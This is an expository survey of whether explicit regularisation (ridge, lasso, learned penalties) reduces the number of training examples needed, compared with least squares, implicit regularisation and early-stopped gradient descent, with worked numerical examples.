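# Explicit regularisation and sample complexity: does regularised training reduce the number of samples needed to learn a distribution?

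## What does it mean to learn a distribution, and what can a penalty change?

Regularisation steers a fitted model towards solutions that are in some sense simple, such as small coefficients or smooth curves. Explicit regularisation does so by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty is usually added because a flexible model trained on few examples will fit the accidents of those examples along with the pattern. Sample complexity is the smallest number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error. Penalised training might therefore be expected to need fewer examples. This has been proved in some settings and is false in others, and the answer depends heavily on what "learn" and "fewer" mean.

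### Two senses of learning

The data distribution is the probability law that generates each training example and each new example, independently of the others. A learner may have one of two tasks. The first is to use labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with the name of the animal in each, to produce a rule that labels new photographs from the same source. This does not require estimating how probable any photograph is. The second is to estimate those probabilities.

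Someone who knows the probability of each label given the input can also predict the label. With two possible labels, the best predictor picks the more likely one. But someone who can predict well doesn't necessarily know the probabilities, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, judge that learning the distribution is usually harder. They cite Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem on the way to the one you have. Most theorems about penalties and sample size concern prediction, so "learning" is best read as learning to predict unless probabilities are explicitly the target.

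The same definitions apply to both. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (Sridharan, 2012) treats learning as choosing a hypothesis h, which incurs a loss on each example. In classification, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In regression, it is the squared difference between the predicted and true values. In density estimation, h is itself a probability density, and the loss is −log h(z), which is large when h assigns a low density to the observed example z.

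### Risk, and the number of examples

The population risk L(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example. Computing it requires knowing the distribution, so people estimate it with the test error, which is the average loss on examples kept out of training. This is a good estimate because the model was fixed before it was tested on those examples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expectation. With 10,000 test examples, it implies that the measured error rate lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with probability at least 95%.

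The training loss, written L̂(h), is the average loss over the n training examples. The same argument fails for it because training chose h using those examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with a learner that memorises the papayas it has tasted and labels all others bad. Its training error is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty, its population risk is one half.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a model with the lowest training loss from some class of models. The papaya memoriser is a valid choice under ERM if the class contains it. The excess risk of a model is its population risk minus the lowest population risk in the class, so it excludes the error that the best model in the class would make.

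A learner's sample complexity, m(ε, δ), is the smallest number of examples with which its excess risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution in a stated family. The definition includes δ because a random sample may be unrepresentative. A problem is learnable if some learner has a finite m(ε, δ) for every positive ε and δ.

For a finite class of N models and a loss between 0 and 1, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ERM succeeds once n reaches 2 log(2N/δ)/ε². With N = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,120 examples. If some model in the class makes no errors, a different argument for classification lowers the requirement to log(N/δ)/ε, or 100 examples. So when a theorem shows that a method needs fewer examples, an assumption about the distribution may account for more of the saving than the method does.

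Both figures are upper bounds. An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of examples that is enough to learn the distribution. A lower bound is a number that a particular method, or any method, needs at minimum. Theorists usually drop the constants. If d is the number of inputs, m = O(d/ε) means that, once d/ε is large enough, m is at most some constant times d/ε, and m = Ω(d/ε) means that it is at least some constant times d/ε. Proving that a penalty reduces the number of examples needed takes an upper bound for the penalised method and a lower bound for the method it is compared with. Two upper bounds can't prove this, because the larger one may only reflect a looser proof.

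Learning requires some prior assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version of the no-free-lunch theorem applies to any learner for two-label classification when the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner and training set size, there is a distribution on which a perfect predictor exists, but the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Learners therefore differ in which distributions they do well on, and a penalty is one way to choose those distributions.

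### The penalised objective

Write w for the adjustable numbers in a model and R(w) for a measure of its complexity. Explicit regularisation replaces the training loss with

L̂(w) + λ R(w),

where λ ≥ 0 is the strength of the penalty. With squared loss, a linear model and R(w) = ‖w‖², the sum of the squared coefficients, this is ridge regression.

The constrained form minimises L̂(w) alone, over models with R(w) ≤ C. This form makes it easy to see why regularisation might reduce the number of examples needed, because the constraint shrinks the class. In the finite-class bound above, going from a million models to a thousand reduces the sufficient number of examples from 3,501 to 2,120. But the constraint may exclude the best model, and no amount of data can then recover it.

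*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls the penalised and constrained forms equivalent in general. This is right for a fixed data set under the usual convexity conditions, where the penalised solution is also the best model among those no more complex than itself. But the constraint level C that matches a given penalty weight λ changes with the data. *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression* argues that, because of this, a ridge regression built on a fixed constraint would have quite different statistical properties from the conventional one. For example, when estimating a single number, a squared penalty always multiplies the estimate by the same factor, while a fixed constraint leaves small estimates unchanged and caps large ones. The difference rarely matters for rates of learning, but it does matter for exact error formulas.

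Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a guarantee for ridge regression when input vectors have length at most 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. If λ = ε/(3B²) and n ≥ 150B²/ε², the expected risk of ridge is within ε of the risk of the best linear predictor whose coefficient vector has length at most B. The bound does not depend on the number of input variables, so it holds even with a million of them. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1 it requires 15,000 examples, which is surely pessimistic. The user also has to know B to set λ.

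A training algorithm can favour simple solutions even when no penalty is added to the objective. This preference is called implicit regularisation. The idea entered deep learning with an experiment by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer to convergence, without a penalty, on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On the digits, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the networks grew beyond that size, although the classical expectation was that they would overfit. Since most of the zero-error solutions of a large network would generalise terribly, they proposed that the optimiser was finding unusually simple ones. Adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each training step and for plain gradient descent amounts to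 a squared-norm penalty, helped slightly on training sets of 2,000 images.

Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, later explained that the initial weights, the update rule, the learning rate and the stopping condition all influence which solution training reaches. A network trained without a penalty may therefore still be regularised, which complicates any comparison between training with and without one.

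### What a penalty is worth: estimating one number

The smallest useful example has one unknown, a mean μ, and n independent measurements of it with variance 1. Suppose that μ² = 0.25. Minimising the average squared distance to the data gives the plain average, whose expected squared error is 1/n. An error of 0.05 therefore takes 20 samples. (The target here is an expected error, which is simpler to handle than the version with δ.)

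Now add the penalty λm², where m is the estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the plain average divided by 1 + λ, or in other words the average multiplied by a factor a = 1/(1 + λ). Its expected squared error is

(1 − a)² μ² + a²/n.

The first term is the squared bias, the error that comes from systematically pulling the estimate towards zero. The second is the variance, the error that comes from the luck of the sample. Shrinking harder raises the one and lowers the other. The sum is smallest at a = nμ²/(nμ² + 1), where it equals 1/(n + 1/μ²). To reach an error ε the best shrunken average thus needs

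n = 1/ε − 1/μ²

samples, and 1/0.05 − 1/0.25 is 16. At that point a = 0.8, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.04.

With μ² = 0.25, the best factor is n/(n + 4), so the estimate is the sum of the measurements divided by n + 4. This is the same as adding four imaginary measurements of zero to the data and taking the average. The penalty supplies the information that μ is not far from zero, and in this problem that information replaces four measurements at any accuracy.

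| Target squared error | Plain average | Best shrunken average | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 16 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 96 | 4% |

A constant saving is substantial when data are scarce and negligible when they are plentiful, but it grows with the number of unknowns. For 1,000 means whose squares add up to 0.25, and a total squared error of 0.05, the same algebra gives 20,000 samples without the penalty and 16,000 with it.

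The example covers both senses of learning. If the task is to predict the next measurement under squared loss, the excess risk is the squared error of the estimate. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and the task is to estimate their density under logarithmic loss, the excess risk is half the squared error.

However, the best penalty strength here is λ = 1/(nμ²), which depends on μ, the number one is trying to estimate. *Ridge Regression* (2019) derives the general version for many coefficients, λ = γσ²/α², where γ is the number of coefficients divided by the number of samples, σ² is the noise variance and α² is the strength of the signal. In practice, the analyst doesn't know σ² or α².

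As *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) restates, Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some positive penalty always gives ridge regression a lower mean squared error than least squares. The formula above shows why. When λ is tiny, the variance falls in proportion to λ while the squared bias grows only in proportion to λ², so a small enough penalty always helps. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) finds the same pattern, to a first approximation, in nonlinear models. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that an infinite λ gives an estimate of zero and an error that is all bias. The theorem guarantees that a good λ exists, but how large it can be depends on the unknown coefficients. For example, with 16 samples and μ² = 0.25, any positive λ below 2/3 beats the plain average and any λ above 2/3 does worse.

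Setting λ = 1 halves the average whatever the sample size. The squared bias alone is then 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the mean squared error never falls to 0.05, however many samples there are. With fewer than 12 samples, though, this estimate still beats the plain average. Whether a penalty is too strong therefore depends on how much data there is, and a sensible λ falls as n grows.

A mistaken belief is less serious, but it can still increase the number of samples needed. If the true mean is 2 instead of 0.5, the rule that adds four imaginary zeros still converges, because its pull towards zero fades as data come in, but it needs 43 samples to reach an error of 0.05, while the plain average needs 20. The belief does not have to be exact, though. Adding four zeros beats the plain average at every sample size as long as μ² is no more than 0.5, twice the value the rule was built for.

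With a single mean, no rule beats the plain average for every possible μ, even if it chooses the strength from the data. For three or more means, Willard James and Charles Stein gave a formula in 1961 that computes the amount of shrinkage from the measurements and has a lower total squared error than the plain averages wherever the true means lie. The improvement is small when the means are far from the point towards which the formula shrinks, so a large improvement still requires a good guess of where the means are.

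### Fewer samples than what?

Sridharan distinguishes the sample complexity of a learning rule from the sample complexity of a problem, which is the lowest that any rule attains. A penalty can make one rule need fewer samples than another, but it can't reduce the sample complexity of the problem, because that minimum is already taken over all rules, including penalised ones. The minimum falls when the problem is restricted to a narrower family of distributions, such as those in which only a few inputs matter. A penalty can then help a rule exploit the restriction, and the open question is whether some rule without a penalty exploits it just as well.

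Regularised training is usually compared with ERM run to convergence. As Sridharan points out, several hypotheses may tie for the lowest training loss, so many different rules count as ERM. A proof that *some* minimiser of the training loss does badly therefore does not show how well the one found by gradient descent would do.

A penalty is less able to improve on training that stops early. In the single-mean example, gradient descent that starts from zero and stops before it converges also returns a shrunken average, so with the right stopping time it gives the same four-sample advantage without a penalty.

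Theorists often use a kernel method as the baseline for neural networks. It predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a similarity function fixed in advance. The common choice is the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. If a network outperforms the kernel method, this shows an advantage in adapting its internal features to the data, but not how much of that advantage is due to the penalty.

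The hardest standard is the best possible learner, as measured by the minimax rate, which is the smallest worst-case error that any learner can guarantee over a family of distributions with n examples. A penalised method can at most match this standard and may fall well short, as it does in the single-mean example. The shrunken average reduced the number of samples needed to 16 by using the exact value of μ². But someone who knows that μ² = 0.25 knows that μ is either 0.5 or −0.5, and only has to find out which. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, guessing 0.5 when their average is positive and −0.5 when it is negative brings the expected squared error below 0.05 with 11 samples.

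## How many examples does a sparsity penalty save when few inputs matter?

The squared penalty in the single-mean example expressed the knowledge that μ is not far from zero. Often the analyst instead knows that most of the inputs are irrelevant, but not which ones. A geneticist predicting a disease from 10,000 gene measurements, for example, may expect about ten to matter. The usual way to express this knowledge is an L1 penalty, λ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

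An L1 penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, whereas the squared (L2) penalty only shrinks them. In the single-mean example, replacing λm² with λ|m| moves the average towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it was within λ/2 of zero.

### Logarithmic against linear growth

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, compared L1 and L2 penalties in logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a label as 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). His L1 learner fits the model on part of the data with ‖w‖₁ at most B, for B = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and keeps the fit with the lowest loss on the rest. Suppose there are d inputs and some good coefficient vector has s non-zero entries, none larger than K in magnitude. Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner gets within ε of that vector's population risk using a number of examples that grows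 as log d times a polynomial in s, K, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

The logarithm comes from the shape of the constraint. Any w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ B is a weighted average of 2d + 1 vectors: zero, and for each input the two vectors that put B or −B on that input alone. If k of these are drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities, their average gives nearly the same predictions as w once k is about B²/ε². There are at most (2d + 1)^k such averages, so the class behaves like a finite class of that size, which needs a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of its size.

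Ng's proof is far too loose to give usable numbers. With 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, its constants give a bound of more than ten trillion examples. The proof does establish how the bound grows with d, which is slowly. Going from 10,000 inputs to a million multiplies it by only about 1.5.

His second theorem is a lower bound for rotation-invariant learners. A learner is rotation-invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input in the same way never changes its prediction. L2-penalised logistic regression has this property, because rotating w along with the inputs changes neither w·x nor the sum of the squared weights. L1-penalised logistic regression does not, because rotation can change the L1 norm. The vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has an L1 norm of 1.41. Ng also lists unpenalised logistic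 regression, the perceptron, support vector machines with most kernels, and ordinary multilayer networks whose initial weights come from a symmetric distribution as rotation-invariant.

For every such learner, Ng proved, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether one input exceeds a threshold, and the learner still needs Ω(d/ε) examples. The proof is short:

1. A standard result says that any learner needs Ω(d/ε) examples for some distribution whose labels follow a linear rule, which may involve all d inputs.
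2. Rotate that distribution until the rule's direction lies along the first axis. Now only the first input matters.
3. The learner's predictions are the same before and after the rotation, so it needs just as many examples for the easy-looking problem as for the hard one.

A rotation-invariant learner can't take advantage of sparsity, because sparsity depends on the choice of axes, which doesn't affect the learner's predictions.

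Suppose the d inputs are independent standard normal variables and y = w*·x, with no noise and ‖w*‖ = 1. Rotating the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so a rotation-invariant learner, such as least squares with an L2 penalty, has the same expected error for every direction of w*. It therefore cannot do better than the best possible learner would if the direction were random. With n < d examples, the data determine only the part of w* that lies in an n-dimensional subspace. The rest is equally likely to have either sign, so the best guess for it is zero. On average the determined part holds a share n/d of the squared length, so the expected excess risk is at least 1 − n/d. With 10,000 inputs, 5,000 noiseless examples leave at least half the error, whatever the strength of the L2 penalty.

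On the distribution in Ng's second theorem, the bound from the first theorem might grow with d, because the relevant input might be so small in scale that K grows with d. Normally distributed inputs avoid this problem. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, note that with such inputs about s log d examples are enough for the solution with the smallest L1 norm to generalise well, while the solution with the smallest L2 norm needs a number of order d.

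Ng's simulations show the same contrast. He used 100 training examples, up to 1,000 normally distributed inputs and a penalty strength chosen on held-out data. With one relevant input, the L1 learner's error barely changed as irrelevant inputs were added, while the L2 learner's rose rapidly towards 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. L1 also had lower error when every input carried some information but each coefficient was half the one before, so its advantage does not require some coefficients to be exactly zero.

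### The lasso's rate, with numbers

The same penalty on least squares is called the lasso. It minimises

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₁.

The lasso's error rate is easy to calculate if the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Without a penalty, each of the d estimated coefficients is off by about σ/√n, where σ² is the noise variance, so the total squared error is about dσ²/n. The lasso moves each estimate towards zero by λ/2. To remove the irrelevant inputs, λ/2 has to exceed the largest of about d chance errors, which is roughly σ√(2 log d / n). This biases each of the s relevant coefficients by about the same amount, so the total squared error is about 2sσ² log d / n.

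Columns can be uncorrelated only when there are at least as many examples as inputs, but the theorems extend the rate to n far below d. The minimax rate is sσ² log(d/s)/n, and a well-tuned lasso attains it, as restated in *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2019).

With d = 10,000, s = 10 and a target squared error of σ², the lasso needs s log d = 10 × 9.21, or about 92 examples, ignoring constants, and least squares needs 10,000. Including the factor of 2 from the calculation above would raise the 92 to 184, which hardly affects the comparison. With a million inputs and the same s, the lasso needs about 138 examples and least squares needs 1,000,000.

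The fast rate requires a condition on the inputs. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example. The restricted eigenvalue condition is that, for some γ > 0, ‖Xw‖²/n ≥ γ‖w‖² for every w whose L1 norm on the irrelevant inputs is at most a fixed multiple of its L1 norm on the relevant ones. It fails if an irrelevant input duplicates a relevant one, since setting w to 1 on the first, −1 on the second and 0 elsewhere gives Xw = 0. No penalty can then identify which of the two is relevant. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, requires ‖Xw‖²/n to be close to ‖w‖² for all sufficiently sparse w. Independent normal inputs have this property with high probability once n is of order s log(d/s), but verifying it for a given table is NP-hard, so the analyst usually has to assume it. Without such a condition, the general bound on the lasso's prediction error falls only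 as √(log d / n), so halving this bound takes four times the data.

### When the signal is dense

If all 10,000 inputs matter, the same formula, s log d, gives 92,100 examples, compared with 10,000 for plain least squares. By this crude count, the sparsity penalty no longer saves examples once the number of relevant inputs, s, reaches d / log d, or about 1,090.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, σ = 1, n = 20,000 and d = 10,000, and every coefficient is 0.01, so their squares add up to 1. The standard threshold σ√(2 log d / n) is then 0.03, three times the size of the coefficients. The lasso sets about 998 in every 1,000 of them to zero, and its squared error is close to 1, the error from setting them all to zero. Least squares has an error of 0.5, and the best squared penalty reduces this to 0.33. The lasso's threshold stays above every coefficient until n passes 184,000.

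An analyst who tuned λ on held-out data would notice the problem and choose a smaller value. With λ near zero, the lasso nearly matches least squares, so the damage is limited when n is larger than d. When n is much smaller than d and the signal is dense, no method in this family works.

### The same saving without an L1 term

Plain gradient descent on w, starting from zero, is rotation-invariant, so the linear lower bound applies to it. A change of variables is enough to avoid this bound. Each coefficient is written as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and gradient descent runs on u and v with the squared loss and no penalty. The predictor is still linear in x. Researchers call it a diagonal linear network because each input passes through its own chain of weights without mixing with the others.

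The gradient with respect to uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, so each step multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. Coefficients grow exponentially, and those that best explain the remaining error grow fastest. If all coefficients start at 10⁻¹², and the relevant ones grow by 2% a step and the others by 1%, the relevant ones reach 1 after about 1,400 steps, when the others are still near one millionth. If they all start at 0.01 instead, the relevant ones reach 1 in about 230 steps, but by then the others have reached 0.1. A small start therefore produces a sparse solution, provided training stops before the irrelevant coefficients also grow large.

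Vaškevičius and colleagues proved that this procedure reaches a squared error of order sσ² log d / n, the lasso's rate, under the restricted isometry property. Zhao, Yang and He (2019), in *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, independently obtained a similar result. When every relevant coefficient is large enough to distinguish from the noise, the rate improves to sσ² log s / n, which doesn't depend on d. The lasso can't match that at its usual setting, because it shrinks each relevant coefficient towards zero by an amount that grows with d. Refitting the selected inputs by least squares removes most of this bias. In the simulations of Vaškevičius and colleagues, gradient descent came close to a least-squares fit using only the relevant inputs. The lasso did worse, even though they tuned it using the true coefficients and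 tuned gradient descent only on validation data.

Their proof requires on the order of s² log(d/s) examples, while the lasso's theory requires on the order of s log(d/s). In the running example, that is 691 examples instead of 69. Their simulations suggest that linear growth in s is enough and that the s² factor comes from the proof.

Woodworth and colleagues studied the same model trained to convergence. As the initial weights shrink to zero, training finds the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm, and as they grow large it finds the one with the smallest L2 norm. So changing only the scale of the initial weights can raise the number of examples needed from about s log d to about d. Getting close to the L1 solution can require exponentially small initial weights with two layers, but only polynomially small ones with three or more. The initial weights must be tiny when the number of examples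 is near the minimum, but they can be much larger with slightly more examples.

Fitting the data exactly is a bad idea when labels are noisy. Li, Hegde and colleagues show in *Implicit Sparse Regularization* (2021) that early stopping is crucial in this case. They also find that deeper networks work with larger initial weights and a wider range of stopping times.

Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly sharpen the account of which solution training reaches:

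- Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, shows that the average of the coefficients over training so far follows the lasso's solutions, with training time acting as 1/λ. In the limit of a small start, the match is exact if the lasso's solutions, scaled by 1/λ, change monotonically as λ falls, which happened in 76% of 1,000 small random problems. Otherwise it is approximate.
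- *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) gives matching upper and lower bounds on how fast the trained solution approaches the smallest-L1 fit as the start shrinks. Its experiments favour three or more layers, especially with noise.
- *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) finds that for deep and for general two-layer versions, the quantity minimised in the limit is a modified L1 norm.
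- Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the analysis from idealised continuous training to actual gradient steps, including stochastic ones, and give conditions on the step size.
- At large learning rates, according to *Mind the Drift* (2026), the outcome depends on the whole training path, which acts like a change in the starting point.

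This approach still assumes sparsity, but through the parametrisation instead of the objective. The parametrisation treats each input separately, so it gives up rotation invariance, as the L1 penalty does. Ordinary weight decay on a two-layer diagonal network is also a lasso penalty on its coefficients, because if w = uv, the smallest possible value of (u² + v²)/2 is |w|. Without an explicit penalty, the user still has to tune the starting scale and the stopping time, which take the place of λ.

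### An experiment with a nonlinear network

Diagonal networks are a theoretical model, but Zhang, Zepeda-Núñez and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the mapping x ↦ Σ xᵢ²*, trained a standard fully connected network with two hidden layers to compute the sum of the squares of d numbers between −1 and 1, for d from 4 to 60. Every input matters, but the connections can be sparse because a small subnetwork could square each number separately. They trained one version with only early stopping, keeping the weights with the lowest validation loss, and another with an added L1 penalty on the weights.

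With 100,000 samples, the test loss grew roughly as d^3.6 without the penalty and d^2.5 with it. With d fixed at 40, the loss fell roughly as n^−0.8 without the penalty and n^−1.0 with it. If the loss is proportional to d^a/n^b, the number of samples n must grow as d^(a/b) to keep the loss constant, which is about d^4.5 without the penalty and d^2.5 with it.

Zhang and colleagues call this "a very rough estimate". They divided one fitted slope by another, assuming the loss has this form, and did not measure how many samples each method needs to reach a given loss. Their three fits of b without the penalty range from 0.745 to 0.82, which alone puts the exponent anywhere from 4.4 to 4.9. They also chose the penalty strength for the best test loss, and d spans only a factor of 15. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, since the penalty improved both slopes.

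It is also weak evidence for sparsity penalties in particular, because an L2 penalty and a penalty on the products of weights along each path through the network also slowed the growth of the loss with d. The path penalty slowed it the most. Ng's theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise, because the L2 penalty is a sum of squares, which rotation leaves unchanged. Building the structure into the network, by applying one small subnetwork to every input and adding up the results, lowered the test loss by orders of magnitude without any penalty.

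### Learning the assumption from unlabelled data

So far the analyst has had to know in advance that the signal is sparse. *Functional Regularization for Representation Learning* (Garg and Liang, 2020) analyses penalties learned from unlabelled examples. The model maps the input to a representation, then predicts the label from that representation. Each possible representation is scored on an auxiliary task that needs no labels, such as reconstructing the input from it, and training allows only those that score well.

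In their simplest theorem all the classes are finite and some model is perfect at both tasks. The sufficient number of labelled examples is then

(1/ε) [ln|F| + ln|H′| + ln(2/δ)],

where F is the class of predictors and H′ is the set of representations that do well on the auxiliary task. Without the auxiliary task, the full class H takes the place of H′. Because only the logarithm counts, the pruning has to be drastic. With ε = 0.1 and 10¹⁰⁰ representations, ruling out 90% of them lowers the bound by 23 labelled examples out of more than 2,300, while cutting the class to 10¹⁰ lowers it by 2,072.

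The number of unlabelled examples has its own bound, which contains the full ln|H| term. If both tasks must reach the same accuracy, the bound on the total number of examples is no lower than before. The gain comes from replacing labelled examples with unlabelled ones, which are often cheaper. These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they suggest a saving but don't prove one.

The auxiliary task has to be relevant to the labels. Garg and Liang give the example of predicting the sum of the inputs, with the auxiliary task of guessing the first input from the others. This auxiliary task doesn't help if the inputs are independent, but it yields a perfect representation if they are all equal.

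In a synthetic test with 100 inputs, a 30-dimensional signal and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the learned penalty needed about 500 labels to reach the error that ordinary training reached with 10,000. But the error of ordinary training stopped falling at about 2,000 labels, which Garg and Liang take as a sign that the penalty also made optimisation easier. Some of the twentyfold difference may therefore come from poor optimisation rather than a shortage of labels.

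## Does ridge regression need fewer examples than gradient descent without a penalty?

Ridge regression can't exploit sparsity, but it can still reduce the number of examples needed when every input matters a little. It can need fewer than half as many examples as least squares fitted to convergence. Compared with gradient descent that stops at the right moment, it saves very few examples at best, and on some problems it needs many more.

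### 100 examples against 262

Suppose there are d = 100 independent inputs with variance 1, and the label is y = w*·x plus noise of variance σ² = 1. Suppose also that ‖w*‖² = 1, so signal and noise contribute equally to the variance of the label. For these inputs, the excess risk of an estimate ŵ is ‖ŵ − w*‖², and a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1.

The formula given earlier for the best ridge penalty yields λ = 100/n here, which is the same as a fixed weight of 100 on the penalty when the squared training errors are summed instead of averaged. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, show that with this penalty and normally distributed inputs, the expected excess risk is the average of

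Σ 1/(sᵢ² + 100),

where s₁, …, s₁₀₀ are the singular values of the input table X. They measure how much the training inputs vary along each of 100 perpendicular directions. For least squares with n > d, the same formula holds without the 100.

Both sums equal the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of A⁻¹, where A = XᵀX + cI, with c = 100 for ridge and c = 0 for least squares. Write e for this trace. When d is large, e follows from a short argument:

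1. The matrix A⁻¹A is the identity, so its trace is d. Splitting A into the contribution of each example and that of the penalty gives d = Σ xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ + c·e.
2. Each term xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ equals q/(1 + q), where q is the same expression with example i left out of A.
3. Example i is independent of the others, so q is close to the trace of the inverse without it. One example hardly changes that trace, so q is close to e.
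4. Therefore d = n·e/(1 + e) + c·e.

Setting c = 0 gives e = d/(n − d). This is the limit that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) report in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Setting c = d gives n = d(1/e − e), which agrees with the closed formula for tuned ridge that Dobriban and Wager (2015) derive in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*. With n = 100, the ridge equation becomes e² + e = 1, so the excess risk is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The risk of least squares diverges at n = 100, and it takes 100 × (1 + 1/0.618), or about 262, examples to reach 0.618. (The exact expectation with 100 normal inputs is d/(n − d − 1), which raises this to 263.)

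| Target excess risk | Least squares | Best ridge | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 262 | 100 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 990 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10,100 | 9,999 | 1% |

The saving is d(1 + e) examples, so it approaches 100 as the target gets stricter. Similarly, in the single-mean example, the penalty saved four measurements at any accuracy. The penalty helps less when the signal is stronger, because the saving is inversely proportional to ‖w*‖². If ‖w*‖² were 10, ridge would need 246 examples to reach an error of 0.618, only slightly fewer than the 262 that least squares needs.

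Least squares also does badly in absolute terms here. It needs 200 examples just to match the model that always predicts zero.

### Why the error peaks when n is near d

With fewer examples than inputs, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm. For this solution, Hastie and colleagues' formula gives an excess risk of (1 − n/d) + n/(d − n) in the example. The risk is 1.5 with 50 examples and 9.1 with 90. It diverges at 100, then falls to 10 at 110 and to 1 at 200. Over part of this range, collecting more data makes the model much worse. Researchers call the fall, rise and second fall of the error "double descent", whether they vary the number of examples or the size of the model.

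The peak comes from directions in which the training inputs barely vary. When n is close to d, some singular value is usually near zero. The data then contain almost no information about w* along that direction, but least squares still fits the noise there, which requires a huge coefficient. A singular value of 0.1 adds 1/0.01 = 100 to the excess risk. Under ridge the same direction adds 1/(0.01 + 100), or about 0.01. The peak is absent when n is far above d, because every direction has enough data, and when n is far below d, because there are so many exact fits that one with small coefficients is available.

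Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the best ridge penalty removes the peak. Adding an example adds a row to X, which can't lower any singular value, by a standard result on matrices. Every term of Σ 1/(sᵢ² + 100) falls as sᵢ grows, so another example never raises the expected risk. The argument works for every d, n, σ and w*, and they extend the result to any penalty stronger than the best one. A penalty that is too weak can leave part of the peak.

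Their theorem requires independent normal inputs of equal variance. They also give a counterexample, with non-normal inputs and noise whose size depends on the input, in which ridge regression does worse with more data even with the best penalty. For correlated normal inputs, they only conjectured that the risk never rises. Patil and Du (2023) proved this in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* for general data distributions, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion and under a mild regularity condition.

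The best penalty λ depends on σ² and ‖w*‖², but a good λ can be chosen without knowing them. Hastie and colleagues show that leave-one-out cross-validation, which picks the λ whose fitted model best predicts each example from the rest, does as well as the best λ in the same limit. So most of the saving in the table should be available in practice when d is large.

### Stopping early instead

So far the comparison has been with least squares fitted to convergence. The natural alternative is gradient descent started from zero and stopped early, which matched the penalty exactly in the single-mean example.

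Let v be the variance of the training inputs along some direction. Ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies the least-squares coefficient in that direction by v/(v + λ). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare this with gradient descent in the limit of small steps, which multiplies the coefficient by 1 − e^(−tv), where t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first because the gradient is larger there. By time t, it has mostly learned the directions with v well above 1/t and has hardly started on those with v well below it. Ridge similarly keeps most of the coefficient where v is well above λ and little of it where v is well below, so t plays the role of 1/λ.

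| Variance along the direction | Share kept by ridge | Share kept by gradient descent with t = 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1λ | 9% | 10% |
| λ | 50% | 63% |
| 10λ | 91% | 99.995% |

Ali and colleagues also show that early-stopped gradient descent exactly solves a penalised problem. Ridge penalises squared coefficients with the same weight, λ, in every direction. Early stopping at time t instead gives a direction with variance v the weight v/(e^(tv) − 1), which is about 1/t when v is small and almost zero when v is large. The implicit regularisation of gradient descent is therefore equivalent to a penalty that adapts to the data.

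They prove that, with t = 1/λ, the expected squared error of the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, whatever the inputs. For prediction on new inputs, they prove the same bound only on average over signals equally likely to point in any direction. If both methods are tuned as well as possible, the ratio for such signals is between 1 and 1.22.

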